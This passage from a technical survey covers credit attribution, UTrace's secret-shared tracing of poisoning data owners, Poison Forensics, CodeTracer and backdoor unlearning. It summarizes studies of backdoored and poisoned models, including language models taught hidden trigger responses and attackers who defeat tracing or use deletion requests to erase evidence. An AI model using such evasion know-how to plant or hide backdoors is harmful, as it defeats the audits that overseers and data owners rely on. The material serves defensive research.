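The list also reveals a little about people who aren't on it. Anyone who sees the cutoff and the list knows that the data contains no record between 3 and 10. Ordinary differential privacy would hide this, but the credit version protects an uncredited person only against evidence that her record is present. The owners of the 3 and the 10 have no protection. Because the learner's choice of these records depends on the data, the curator doesn't know whose permission to ask for until the model is trained. If the owner of the 10 refuses, the curator has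 to retrain without that record and then ask the owner of the 12.

### How much can such a learner learn?

A theorem by Livni and colleagues extends the cutoff example to a wide range of problems. In these problems, a learner picks one yes-or-no rule from a class of rules, given examples that at least one rule in the class fits perfectly. The complexity of the class is measured by its VC dimension d, the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. For cutoffs on a line, d is 1. The theorem guarantees that for any class with a finite d, some learner can reach any desired accuracy from n examples while crediting only on the order of d log n of them, with ε = δ = 0. This learner needs only slightly more examples than ordinary learning.

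The proof uses a variant of AdaBoost, a standard algorithm that combines many simple rules by a weighted vote and trains each new rule with more weight on the examples that earlier rules got wrong. About log n rules are enough to fit all the data, and roughly d examples determine each rule, so about d log n examples determine the whole vote. The variant chooses these examples at random, much like a raffle. In raffles that ticket 7 doesn't win, the winners are distributed exactly as if ticket 7 had never been entered. Likewise, in runs where the algorithm doesn't choose a given example, the chosen examples are distributed exactly as if that example had never been in the data. The model depends only on the chosen examples, so the definition holds exactly.

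Livni and colleagues leave open whether the length of the list could stop growing with n. Researchers have known since 2016 that it could for sample compression without the stability requirement, but the 2016 bound grew exponentially with d. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reduces the bound to about d² log² d, with a proof found by AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. It doesn't show that the compression scheme is stable, so removing an unchosen example might change the model. The result describes how the bound grows with d, and with the constants in the proof, the bound is above two billion examples even for d = 1.

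Results for the private-selection version are much less favorable. Suppose a tenth of the records are useful and the learner should pick as many of them as possible. With ε = 1, it can randomly mark each useful record with probability 73 percent and each useless one with probability 27 percent, then choose among the marked records. Out of 1,000 records, it marks about 73 useful and 242 useless ones, so 23 percent of its choices are useful, compared with 10 percent for random picks. Livni and colleagues prove that if a share p of the data has some property, the expected share among the chosen records is at most p · e^ε + δn, so no private selection can do much better.

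This limit applies equally to harmful records. If one record in a thousand is harmful and ε = 1, a privately chosen list of 1,000 records would contain fewer than three harmful ones on average, ignoring δ, compared with one in a random list. A list that protects the people on it is therefore almost useless for finding a planted record.

The same limit leads to a theorem about learning. For any class of rules, either a learner can manage with ordinary differential privacy and no exempt records, or private selection needs a number of exempt records at least proportional to 1/α, where α is the error rate. For a fixed d, a number of that order would be enough to learn the rule from the exempt records alone, so the private ones would hardly help. The proof shows that a learner with too few exempt records could be turned into one with none:

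1. Hide the real records among copies of a dummy record, so that only one record in 64k · e^ε is real.
2. By the limit above, the learner's k choices contain on average at most 1/32 of a real record, including the allowance for δ. At least 31 times out of 32, they are all dummies.
3. If a real record does get chosen, discard the model and output a fixed rule. Otherwise keep the model, which used every real record privately. Either way the output satisfies differential privacy.
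4. An error rate of α on the mixture means at most 64k · e^ε · α on the real records, because they are such a small part of it.
5. If k were far below 1/α, this error would be small, and the result would be an accurate private learner with no exempt records. For cutoffs that can be any real number, earlier work had proved that no such learner exists.

The theorem matters less in practice because computers store numbers with limited precision, which makes every class finite. Every finite class has a private learner, though that learner may need a great deal of data.

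Alon, Bassily and Moran (2019), in *Limits of Private Learning with Access to Public Data*, had already proved the 1/α limit for public records fixed in advance. They also found that when no rule fits the data perfectly, roughly d/α public records and d/α² private ones are enough to get within α of the best rule. The public records don't need labels, and for α = 1 percent, about one is needed for every hundred private records.

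### Text generated token by token

A language model writes one token at a time, and a user would want credits for the resulting text rather than for the whole model. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*, study a version of the definition that credits sources for individual texts, but it covers only documents the model can consult while it writes, such as a searchable database, not its training data. They leave crediting training records for individual outputs to future work and expect it to be harder.

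Cohen and Zhang show that crediting documents separately for each token and then combining the lists can fail, even if every token meets the definition exactly. In their example, there is one document and the text has two tokens, each "a" or "b". The first is "a" with a small probability, here 1 percent, whether or not the document is available. After "a", the second token is always "b" without the document. With the document, the second token is "b" half the time, and the model gives no credit, and "a" the other half, and the model credits the document. After "b", the second token is always "a", and the model credits the document even though it made no difference.

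| Text | With the document | Without the document |
|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.5%, no credit | 1% |
| aa | 0.5%, credit | never |
| ba | 99%, credit | 99% |

When the model doesn't credit the document, the text is always "ab", but it would have been "ab" only 1 percent of the time if the document had never been available. The definition requires these two probabilities to be close, but we can make them as far apart as we like by making the first "a" rarer.

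Most of this gap arises because the model credits the document unnecessarily. If it stopped crediting the document after "b", the two figures for "ab" would be about 0.5 and 1 percent, though even a factor of two can build up over a long text.

Cohen and Zhang also consider adding credits to an existing model without changing the texts it produces. They prove that the number of queries this takes can grow exponentially with the length of the text. In their example, a model writes random 0s and 1s, and the document changes the odds of the next digit only after one secret string. The best crediting scheme must credit the document with a fixed probability, say 90 percent, whenever the text so far matches the start of the secret string, and never otherwise. Anyone could then use the credits to find the string digit by digit. Finding it from the original model means trying an enormous number of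 strings, so a program that adds the credits would need on the order of 10²⁷ queries for a string of 100 digits.

The barrier depends on several assumptions:

- δ is zero.
- The program can only query the model, not inspect how it works.
- The distribution of texts stays exactly the same.
- The program's probability of crediting the document is within 50 percentage points of the lowest that the definition allows. Even a rough approximation of the best scheme is therefore hard to compute.

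It is also a worst-case result. A developer can inspect its own model, and for the models in this example Cohen and Zhang already give the right credits. The assumption about δ also, oddly, requires the scheme to credit the document 90 percent of the time for a text written from scratch, even though the document changes the outcome with a probability below one in 10³⁰. Cohen and Zhang say this makes them question the definition. A δ of 10⁻³⁰ would remove the need for credit in that case, but it is not known whether a positive δ removes the barrier in general.

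Checking a single short answer is much easier. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, gave language models a question and a suggested answer, then asked the question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model first gave the suggested answer, then repeated it at most once in the four later attempts. When asked what they had relied on, eleven leading models scored between 50 and 66 percent, where guessing would score 50. Four smaller models trained on the results of such tests scored 85 to 90 percent. The method has no formal guarantee, and repeating the test for training data would require retraining the model.

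### Poisoners and the length of the list

Credit attribution could help with oversight by limiting the records that can have large effects to a list short enough for people to read. Such a short list is realistic for simple classifiers but not yet for large language models. The VC dimension of a neural network tends to grow with its number of parameters. For a model the size of VaultGemma, d log n would exceed the number of training records, so the theorem would allow a list that names all of them. The theorem also assumes that some rule fits every example, and a planted record with a false label can make that assumption false.

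The definitions do not require consent, so the developer has to enforce it separately. If only records with permission can be exempt from the guarantee, a poisoner who refuses permission poses little danger, because the guarantee keeps the effect of a single planted record small. Agreeing makes the poisoner more dangerous, since the effect of a credited record has no limit, but it also puts the record on the list, where the developer can inspect it before releasing the model.

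Harm spread over many records is harder to deal with. When ε is above zero, hundreds of planted records could each stay off the list and still change the model together, as with ordinary differential privacy. In the exact version, at least one of them must be on the list if together they change the model, but the list may include only one at a time. Suppose someone plants the records 4 and 4.1, both labeled "yes", in the cutoff example. The cutoff drops from 6.5 to 3.5, and the list is {3, 4}. If the auditor removes the 4 and retrains, the cutoff rises only to 3.55, and the 4.1 replaces the 4 on the list. With 250 planted records, the auditor might have to repeat this 250 times, unless the first one found makes the rest recognizable.

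## UTrace: finding a bad contributor when nobody may see the data

Hospitals or banks that want to train a model together often aren't allowed to show each other their records. Cryptography lets them train on the combined data without doing so, but if one of them plants a backdoor, nobody can search the records for it. UTrace is a procedure for finding out which data owner caused a model's misbehavior while everyone's records stay hidden. It ranks the owners rather than individual records.

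### Training on records that stay hidden

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without revealing the data to each other. A common technique, secret sharing, splits each number into random-looking parts called shares. Suppose one owner holds the toy model's records 1 and 2, which add up to 3, and another holds 3 and 10, which add up to 13. They agree to keep only the last two digits of every sum.

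1. The first owner picks a random number, 58, keeps it and sends 45 to the second owner, because 58 + 45 = 103, which counts as 3.
2. The second owner picks 71, sends it to the first owner and keeps 42, because 71 + 42 = 113, which counts as 13.
3. The first owner adds 58 and 71 and gets 29. The second adds 45 and 42 and gets 87.
4. They reveal these two numbers, which add up to 116, or 16. Dividing by four gives the mean, 4.

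A single share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so it reveals nothing. But MPC doesn't limit what someone can learn from the result. With only two owners, each can subtract its own sum from 16 to learn the other's.

The parties can also multiply shared numbers by exchanging messages, and addition and multiplication are enough to approximate neural network training. Divisions, square roots and comparisons take many more messages, which makes training slow.

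Federated learning avoids most of this work. Each owner trains on its own records and sends a server only an update, which is a proposed change to the shared model. The server then averages the updates. Because an update can reveal a lot about the owner's records, secure aggregation hides the updates too. Each pair of owners agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. If the updates are 1, 2 and 9, and the pairs' random numbers are 50, 20 and 7, the owners send 71, −41 and −18. The server can't read any of the updates, but when it adds the numbers it receives, the random numbers cancel out and the total is 12.

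The total would also be 12 if the updates were 4, 4 and 4, so if the 9 came from a poisoner, the server couldn't see that it stood out. Going by the papers cited in *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025), researchers have worked on poisoning in federated learning since about 2018, a year after a practical protocol for secure aggregation appeared. MPC has the same weakness. *Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning* describes MPC as sacrificing robustness for privacy, because a malicious participant can covertly influence the model.

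The strongest MPC protocols detect any party that departs from the agreed calculation, but a poisoner can follow every step correctly and still supply bad records. The parties can also check the records without revealing them, for example to confirm that every pixel value is within the normal range, but a carefully poisoned image would pass.

### How an investigation works

*Poison Forensics*, by Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, proposes that an investigator with open access to the training records group them and discard the innocent ones until the poisoned ones remain. UTrace has to work without reading any of the records. To prepare for this, the parties stop at 20 to 50 points during training to store a checkpoint, along with a gradient for every training record, all as secret shares.

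Complete gradients would take up far too much space. Storing them for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images at 50 checkpoints, with a network of about 11 million parameters, would require about 28 trillion numbers. UTrace therefore uses only the gradients of the network's last layer or two. For CIFAR-10, it compresses each gradient to 64 random weighted sums of its original numbers, which reduces the total to 160 million. On average, the inner products between compressed gradients equal those between the uncompressed ones.

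An investigation starts when someone reports a particular wrong answer, such as the model labeling a photograph of a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign.

1. At each stored checkpoint, the parties calculate the gradient for the reported case, using the wrong answer as its label, and compress it in the same way as the others.
2. They compare it with the stored gradient of every training record z:

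   I(z, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ (∇L(q, θᵢ) · ∇L(z, θᵢ)) / (‖∇L(q, θᵢ)‖ ‖∇L(z, θᵢ)‖)

3. For each owner, they average the k highest scores among its records, with k = 32 in most of the experiments.
4. They rank the owners by this average, or accuse every owner above a certain threshold.

The formula is TracIn with each gradient divided by its length, so only direction counts. Length would be misleading because a model that has learned a backdoor fits the planted records well, which makes their gradients short.

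The averaging in step 3 is meant to stop an owner from hiding a few planted records among thousands of ordinary ones. Suppose an owner has 5,000 images, of which 40 are planted and score 0.9, while the rest average 0.1. All its images together average 0.106, close to an honest owner's 0.1. Its 32 highest-scoring images average 0.9, whereas an honest owner's might average 0.3.

The parties do all of this on shares. To reduce the number of slow operations, they first use ordinary inner products to pick out the most promising records, 512 per owner for CIFAR-10, and calculate the full score only for those. Because the pattern of lookups would reveal which records were chosen, the parties sort all of an owner's records with a method whose steps don't depend on the data, and each record's data moves along with its score. For text, this first selection missed the planted records, so the parties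 have to score every record in full.

At the end, they reveal the ranking or the list of accused owners. The records, gradients and scores of individual records stay hidden. In MPC the parties decide in advance who can open a result, so the ranking could go to all the owners or only to an outside auditor.

### How often UTrace found the poisoners

The UTrace paper tests the method against ten attacks on four datasets: CIFAR-10, small pictures of clothing, film reviews and features of malicious software. It usually divides each dataset almost evenly among ten owners, one to four of whom are poisoners. It sets the threshold from the ordinary mistakes of models trained on clean data, at a level where an owner would be wrongly accused 0.1 percent of the time.

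The UTrace paper compares its method with approximate unlearning, which is used by Camel, the only earlier traceback tool for MPC. For each owner, approximate unlearning briefly retrains a copy of the model to make its predictions on that owner's records uncertain, then checks whether the reported wrong answer has become less likely. The table shows the share of poisoners that each method accused on CIFAR-10.

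| Attack | Planted images | UTrace, one poisoner | UTrace, four poisoners | Unlearning, one poisoner | Unlearning, four poisoners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2,500 | 99.8% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Subpopulation | 1,000 | 72% | 24% | 92% | 2% |
| Witches' Brew | 500 | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent | 500 | 35% | 0.2% | 79% | 9% |

BadNets adds a visible mark to images and gives them a wrong label, while the subpopulation attack mislabels images that resemble a small target group. The other two leave the labels correct and change the images only slightly, so the planted records look much more like ordinary ones.

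UTrace's rankings were better than its accusations. When four poisoners used Witches' Brew, UTrace accused nobody, but it still ranked a poisoner first in every test. An auditor could use the ranking to decide which owner to question first, but some owner will rank first even when nobody has poisoned anything.

UTrace had a clearer advantage on film reviews. With four poisoners, it identified between 34 and 85 percent of them, depending on the attack, while unlearning identified at most 5 percent. On malicious software, also with four poisoners, UTrace identified 98 percent of them when they used one kind of backdoor and 2 percent when they used another.

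The results also depend on k. For BadNets with four poisoners, raising k from 32 to 64 reduced the share of them accused from nearly all to under 40 percent. The UTrace paper attributes such drops to ordinary records diluting the average, but each poisoner had about 625 planted images, more than enough to fill the top 64. For the subpopulation attack, k = 256 worked best, so an auditor who doesn't know the kind of attack can't tell which value to use.

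### Several owners with the same poison

Garima and colleagues argued that leave-one-out tests can miss copied records, and a theorem in the UTrace paper extends this to data owners who plant the same backdoor. Ordinary images don't contain the backdoor's trigger, so a large enough network can fit both the ordinary and the planted images as well as possible. The same models therefore still fit the data best after the auditor removes one of these owners' data.

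Exact retraining does worse than approximate unlearning here, because approximate unlearning makes the model's predictions on the planted images uncertain, which damages the backdoor. UTrace avoids the problem because, like TracIn, it scores each copy separately.

Poisoners can also design an attack to defeat unlearning. In one test, the poisoners gave random labels to many of the images with the trigger, so that the model never had high confidence in its predictions for them. They also made the backdoor switch every category to a different one. With a single poisoner, unlearning identified the poisoner in less than 1 percent of cases, and UTrace did so in 99.8 percent.

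UTrace was still less able to flag poisoners when there were more of them. This may be partly because its threshold applies to standardized scores, which measure how many standard deviations each owner is from the group's average. If one poisoner scores 0.9 and nine honest owners score 0.3, the poisoner is 3 standard deviations above the average. If four of the ten owners are poisoners, the average and the spread both rise, and each poisoner is only 1.2 standard deviations above the average. That would fit the Witches' Brew results, where poisoners ranked highest but none crossed the threshold.

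UTrace assumes that fewer than half of the owners are malicious. *PPFPL* (2025), a design for organizations that train a model jointly, makes the same assumption on the grounds that large organizations have a reputation to protect. The assumption is less convincing if anyone can join, because one poisoner could sign up as several owners.

### The cost of the encrypted version

The designers measured UTrace's accuracy separately from its running time in MPC. They timed the MPC version under each of two assumptions: that all parties follow the protocol but may try to learn each other's data, and that some may cheat. The table gives the times for CIFAR-10.

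| Task | Parties follow the protocol | Parties may cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation for UTrace, local network | 374 hours | 1,372 hours |
| Preparation for Camel, local network | 696 hours | 2,734 hours |
| One UTrace investigation, local network | 44–48 seconds | 187–217 seconds |
| One UTrace investigation, long-distance network | 105–106 minutes | 370–374 minutes |

Once the preparation is done, Camel is faster. An investigation takes 27 seconds on a local network and 73 minutes over a long distance, even when the parties may cheat. Camel runs only one prediction per owner, whereas UTrace calculates a gradient at every checkpoint.

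If poisoning is rare, the preparation matters much more than the investigations. With protection against cheating, UTrace's preparation takes 57 days for a network with about a ninetieth of VaultGemma's parameters, so it would be impractical for a language model of VaultGemma's size.

The less resource-intensive protocol also leaves a gap in the audit. Researchers have shown that a party who tampers with the hidden calculations can shift, shrink or enlarge the gradients and so poison the model during training. The owners' records could then all be clean, leaving no planted records for UTrace to find.

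### What can go wrong for honest owners

The ranking can reveal information about innocent owners, because an owner's position shows how closely its records resemble the reported case. A hospital that treats many patients with a rare disease may rank near the top whenever the case concerns that disease. Someone who could request many investigations could learn what kinds of patients each hospital treats. The parties could limit the number of investigations, or reveal only the names of owners above the threshold.

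They could also add noise, and UTrace's scores are better suited to this than influence functions are. Rescaling the step sizes in the formula to add up to 1 keeps every record's score between −1 and 1. At fixed checkpoints, replacing one record can then change the average of an owner's top 32 by at most 2/32. For ε = 1, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 0.09, which would leave the gap between 0.3 and 0.9 in the example clearly visible. Because the checkpoints also depend on the records, training would have to be differentially private as well. Together, the noise and private training would protect individual patients but wouldn't hide that a hospital has hundreds with the same disease.

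With ten owners, a false accusation rate of 0.1 percent per owner means about one false accusation for every hundred ordinary mistakes reported. In tests with 20 owners, the rate reached 0.4 percent in one case. Real consortia may have higher rates, because their members' data differ from one another much more than the almost identical portions in the experiments. An honest owner with unusual records is probably the most likely to be accused. Setting the threshold may also be hard, because it requires data known to be clean, and nobody can inspect the owners' records to make sure.

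A correct accusation doesn't establish intent either. A hospital's records could contain planted images because someone outside deceived the hospital.

Owners may also be able to manipulate the scores. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) showed that one participant in federated learning can inflate its own attribution score and change other participants' scores, usually with little effect on the model's accuracy. A standard filter for suspicious updates almost never caught the manipulation. The paper studied scores that reward useful contributions and did not test UTrace, where a poisoner would want to lower its own score or raise someone else's. UTrace's designers acknowledge that an attack might work without making the planted records' gradients resemble the gradient of the reported case.

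A false report could also cause trouble, for instance if a competitor made up a wrong answer that resembled another owner's data. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) presents Arc, a system that links the training, the model's answers and the later audit through short cryptographic receipts. These could let an auditor check that the reported answer came from the model and that the investigation uses the same data as the training.

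### Keeping the evidence hidden but available

Some earlier designs rely on the owners to keep their data. *A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (2025) describes Cerebro, in which every owner gives the others a cryptographic commitment to its data before training. The commitment works like a fingerprint, so the owner can't later pass off different data as the original. In an audit, all the owners must resubmit their data so the system can check it against the commitments. But if an owner claims to have lost its data, the others can't prove otherwise.

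UTrace avoids this problem because the stored gradients are enough for an investigation, so the owners can delete their records after training. The parties must still keep the shares of the gradients and the checkpoints for as long as they may want to investigate. For CIFAR-10 this comes to 3,200 numbers per image, slightly more than the 3,072 in the image itself. If enough of the parties pooled their shares, they could read the gradients and might learn a good deal about the deleted images.

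The shares can also be lost. In the two-owner example, recovering a number requires both shares, so a poisoner who held one could block an investigation by destroying it. Other forms of secret sharing can recover the data without every party's share, but this also lets a smaller group read it.

The choice of checkpoints can't be corrected afterwards. UTrace spaces them evenly, and the paper notes that the method may work less well if the model learns the planted behavior very early or very late in training.

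Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) present FLForensics in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* and describe it as the first method of this kind for federated learning. They argue that defenses during training often fail when participants' data differ a lot or many participants are malicious, so investigating afterward matters more. Any investigation that compares individual updates would conflict with secure aggregation, which lets the server see only their sum. To make it possible, the owners would have to store their updates in some hidden form, as UTrace does with gradients.

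### Audits inside secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the computer's owner can't read. The processor signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program. Data owners could check this statement before sending their encrypted records to the sealed area. An auditor's program could then read every record, use any attribution method or retrain the model without one owner's records, and release only the result the data owners had agreed to.

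This would be much faster than MPC, which is hard to use with large amounts of data. De Viti, Sheff and colleagues (2025) argue that large-scale secure analysis of personal data has lacked a way to spread MPC over many machines without weakening it.

Secure hardware requires everyone to trust the manufacturer and the chip, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such chips. If all the records are in one sealed area, a single successful attack can expose them all. The parties could run MPC with each party's share in a different manufacturer's hardware, so that an attacker would have to break into more than one kind of chip, but the calculations would be slow again. An attestation also doesn't show whether the owners have planted bad records, so the auditor would still have to look for them.

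## Tracing poisoned data after records have been deleted

UTrace can work without the training records because the parties stored gradients in advance. Large-scale developers typically keep no gradients, according to *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026), so their investigators have to start from the records. If the developer has deleted some of those records, the behavior they caused can remain in the model with no record left to explain it.

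### How Poison Forensics works

Shan and colleagues presented Poison Forensics in 2022 as the first tool that accurately traces a neural network's misbehavior to poisoned training records. It needs the model, all the training data and one reported wrong answer. It then works by elimination:

1. For each record, calculate the gradient that would push the model toward having no opinion about it, with equal probabilities for every label. This approximates how the parameters would change if the model unlearned the record.
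2. Split the records into two clusters with similar gradients. Poisoned records tend to end up together because they taught the model the same thing.
3. Make a copy of the model that unlearns one cluster. The copy trains toward equal probabilities on those records and toward the recorded labels on all the others.
4. Give the copy the reported case. If it is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original model was, treat the cluster as innocent and discard it.
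5. Split the remaining records again, and continue until no further cluster qualifies as innocent.

In a test with the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, the original model's average loss on the wrong answer was 0.09, which corresponds to a confidence of about 91 percent in that answer. Unlearning a clean cluster of training data raised this confidence to about 98 percent, because poisoned data then made up a larger share of what remained. Unlearning a poisoned cluster lowered it to about 0.1 percent.

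The tool tests groups because one poisoned record among thousands has little effect alone. Influence functions, which score records one at a time, had less than 69 percent precision and recall against the same attack. Precision is the share of flagged records that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned records that are flagged.

Shan and colleagues tested six attacks. Three of them (BadNets, Trojan and a physical backdoor triggered by real eyeglasses) mislabel the planted images, while the other three leave the labels correct.

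| Attack | Training data | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| Trojan | 2.6 million faces | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Physical backdoor | 762 faces | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Bullseye Polytope | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 |
| Malware backdoor | 600,000 software files | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

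The paper gives the lowest figures, 98.4 percent precision and 96.8 percent recall, as its overall result. Results for three of the attacks were about as good on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs.

The records the tool missed seem to have mattered little. When Shan and colleagues removed the missed images from the physical-backdoor data and repeated the attack, its success rate fell by 0.08 percent. Removing the same number of randomly chosen poisoned images lowered it by 1.02 percent.

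They also tested the tool against attackers who knew how it worked and tried to disguise the planted records. Precision stayed above 94 percent for every disguise that left the attack working at all.

Poison Forensics identifies records, so accusing a contributor also requires a reliable log of where each record came from. As with UTrace, a false report could make the tool produce a wrong result, so Shan and colleagues want a person to confirm the result before anyone acts on it.

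### Later tools, including for language models

Poison Forensics was less accurate on models that write code. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned such models on 80,000 clean Python files and usually 20 poisoned ones. The poisoned files taught the models to suggest insecure code when a trigger appeared. Across eight attacks and three kinds of insecure code, Poison Forensics missed between 17 and 89 percent of the poisoned files. Gao and colleagues attribute this to poisoned code that looks harmless and doesn't form a separate cluster. Poisoned data was also much rarer here than in the BadNets tests, where it made up a tenth of the data.

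Their own tool, CodeTracer, missed at most 3 percent without using the model's parameters. A separate language model first describes what is unsafe about the reported code. A search program then retrieves the 500 training files with the most similar code, and the language model checks whether each one contains the same unsafe behavior. An investigation took about 47 seconds and cost 33 cents.

CodeTracer also flagged between 25 and 72 clean files per investigation, less than a tenth of a percent of all clean files. Most of the tests had only 20 poisoned files, so most of the files flagged in those tests were clean. Removing every flagged file still cut the attack's success rate to 3 percent or less. The flagged files would need careful review before anyone used them to accuse contributors.

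Searching for similar text can also miss planted behavior, which may not appear anywhere in the training data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on text in which less than 0.005 percent of the tokens were poisoned. The models learned secret responses to secret prompts, but those responses never appeared in the text, so searching for them would find nothing even if the full training data had been kept.

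A method that examines the model might do better in such cases, though nobody has shown this. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) compares training records using the model's internal representations instead of gradients of its parameters. It tested this method on three language models fine-tuned on 5,000 instruction examples, 5 percent of them poisoned. The method found the backdoor examples with nearly 100 percent precision, while methods based on ordinary gradients did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were very similar.

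All these tools assume that the investigator still has the training data.

### When the poison is gone but the model remains

Suppose someone planted 1,000 poisoned records, and the developer deleted 400 of them before anyone noticed the backdoor. If Poison Forensics still finds 96.8 percent of the remaining 600, it will flag about 581 records, or 58 percent of the original poison. Shan and colleagues gave the tool the full training set, so their tests don't show whether it would find the same share with records missing.

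The tool would have found almost every poisoned record in the file, but the investigator could not tell from its output that another 400 had existed.

Who deleted the records matters more than how many are missing. Suppose the 1,000 records came from five accounts with 200 each. If each account lost 80 records, the tool would find about 116 from each, and the investigator could identify all five accounts. If two accounts lost all their records, the tool would still find 581 in total, but about 194 would come from each of the other three accounts and none from those two. Attackers can abuse deletion requests in this way to remove traces, and *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists malicious unlearning as a category of attack.

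If all 1,000 poisoned records are gone, the tool could wrongly rule out an attack. Shan and colleagues suggest using its first round to separate poisoning from ordinary mistakes. If the wrong answer changes no matter which cluster is unlearned, they conclude that poisoning wasn't the cause. In their tests, the tool never misclassified an ordinary error or a manipulated input as poisoning. But when the poison is missing, both clusters contain only clean records, and the extra training on clean records may weaken the backdoor whichever cluster the copy unlearns. The tool would then report an ordinary mistake. If the backdoor survived in both copies, the tool would discard both clusters and have no records left to examine.

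The 58 percent figure also gives every poisoned record equal weight, although in some attacks certain records matter more than others. In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) trace poison from a single misclassified image by calculating every training record's influence on the wrong answer. They then repeat the calculation with the image randomly relabeled and blurred, rotated or recolored. They flag records whose influence drops almost every time, since these are tied to the wrong answer itself.

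A test of the method on CIFAR-10 used 500 images planted by Witches' Brew, an attack that makes the model misclassify one chosen photograph. The method found 19.4 percent of the planted images, or about 97. Retraining without the records it flagged cut the attack's success rate from 100 percent to zero, while retraining without the other 80.6 percent of the planted images left it at 100 percent.

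They conclude that a small part of the poison caused nearly all of the attack's effect. The comparison does not fully isolate that part, because the method removed roughly 2,800 clean images along with the 97 planted ones (a precision of 3.3 percent), and losing the clean images may have helped to defeat the attack. Still, defeating the attack clearly did not require removing the other 403 planted images. If a developer had deleted only the important fifth, an investigator could recover 80 percent of the poison and still lack the records that caused the failure.

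### When innocent records are missing, or the model is new

Deleting clean records should do much less harm. If 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images are poisoned and the developer deletes half of the rest, the poisoned share rises from 10 to about 18 percent. Shan and colleagues tested models whose training data was up to 50 percent poison, and the tool's precision stayed above 95 percent and its recall above 92 percent. However, the tool examined the same records the model had trained on, so these results are only indirect evidence about a dataset that has shrunk since training. CodeTracer judges each file separately, so missing files would barely affect its results.

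Selective deletion could be a bigger problem. Jia and colleagues found that Poison Forensics performed worse when the training data was unbalanced. If most of the unpoisoned stop signs were deleted from a collection of traffic photographs, the tool would have fewer ordinary examples to compare with the poisoned ones. A contributor whose unpoisoned records were deleted would also find it harder to show that she hadn't poisoned the data.

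Suppose the developer retrains after the deletion on a file that still contains 600 of the 1,000 poisoned records, and the new model also has the backdoor. The file then contains everything that caused the new model's behavior, which is the situation the tool was designed for. The tool could find about 97 percent of those 600 records, but it still couldn't identify the two accounts whose records had all been deleted.

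If the developer deleted all the poisoned records before retraining, the new model should be free of the backdoor. That protects future users but doesn't help someone the old model harmed. If the developer kept a copy of the old model, the investigator could reproduce the failure but not trace it to a record.

### Repairing a model when only part of the poison is known

If a developer removes only the poisoned records they have found and retrains, the new model learns the same backdoor from the ones they missed. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, manipulating 1 percent of the training images in their main experiments. Retraining failed even when they had identified 80 percent of the manipulated images. On CIFAR-10 with a BadNets trigger, that would leave about 100 poisoned images among nearly 50,000.

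For this reason, *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also rejects retraining as the standard when unidentified poisoned data may remain. Retraining is the ideal in privacy cases because the developer knows exactly which records to forget.

In the earlier example, 400 of the 1,000 poisoned records had already been deleted, and the tool found 581 of the remaining 600. If the developer removes those 581 and retrains, only 19 poisoned records remain in the training data. If the developer had kept everything and found the same 581, 419 would remain. Deletion therefore makes it harder to find out who planted the backdoor but easier to train a model without it, provided the developer retrains.

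Other methods repair the existing model. Selective Synaptic Dampening, one of the methods Goel and colleagues tested, shrinks parameters that matter much more for the known poison than for the training data as a whole. For example, if a parameter's importance is 50 for the poison and 2 for all the data, the ratio is 25. With a threshold of 10, a typical version would multiply that parameter by 2/50, or 0.04. Parameters with ratios below the threshold stay the same.

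Removing a backdoor can work with few known poisoned images because all the poisoned images share a trigger, so a sample is enough to locate the parameters that respond to it. Goel and colleagues removed a BadNets backdoor when only 10 percent of the poisoned images were known, though the model's overall accuracy dropped significantly. The method failed completely when the manipulation swapped labels between two similar categories, such as cats and dogs.

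In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) improved how the method measures importance and decides how much to change. They measured how often a repaired model correctly classified images with the trigger, as a percentage of the rate for a model trained without poison. The first column of figures averages cases where 10 to 100 percent of the poison was known.

| Repair | 10 to 100 percent of poison known | One poisoned image known |
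|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 18% |
| Retraining without the known poison | 41% | 19% |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 83% | 18% |
| Potion | 94% | 68% |

Potion lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 5.7 for the older method in the first set of tests. An investigator who had found 58 percent of the poison would have far more than the minimum these methods need. But this kind of repair changes the model's parameters without identifying the missing records or who planted the poison.

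Unlearning can fail even when every poisoned record is known. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) compared about 20 unlearning methods on a CIFAR-10 model trained with 5,000 known poisoned images. Most methods removed the backdoor and kept the model's accuracy, but one made the model give the same answer to nearly every image, and another left the attack working 35 percent of the time. When the poison consisted of swapped labels instead, some methods restored the model's accuracy on new images, but the model still gave the poisoned images their planted labels. A record can therefore still affect a model after it has been deleted from the training data and someone has tried to remove its effect.

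### What a developer could keep instead of the data

Poison Forensics can't run in advance because it starts from a wrong answer someone has already noticed. A developer who expects deletion requests would have to decide beforehand what to keep, within legal limits. The table compares four options based on how each works, not on side-by-side experiments.

| What the developer keeps | What an investigator could do | What it could reveal |
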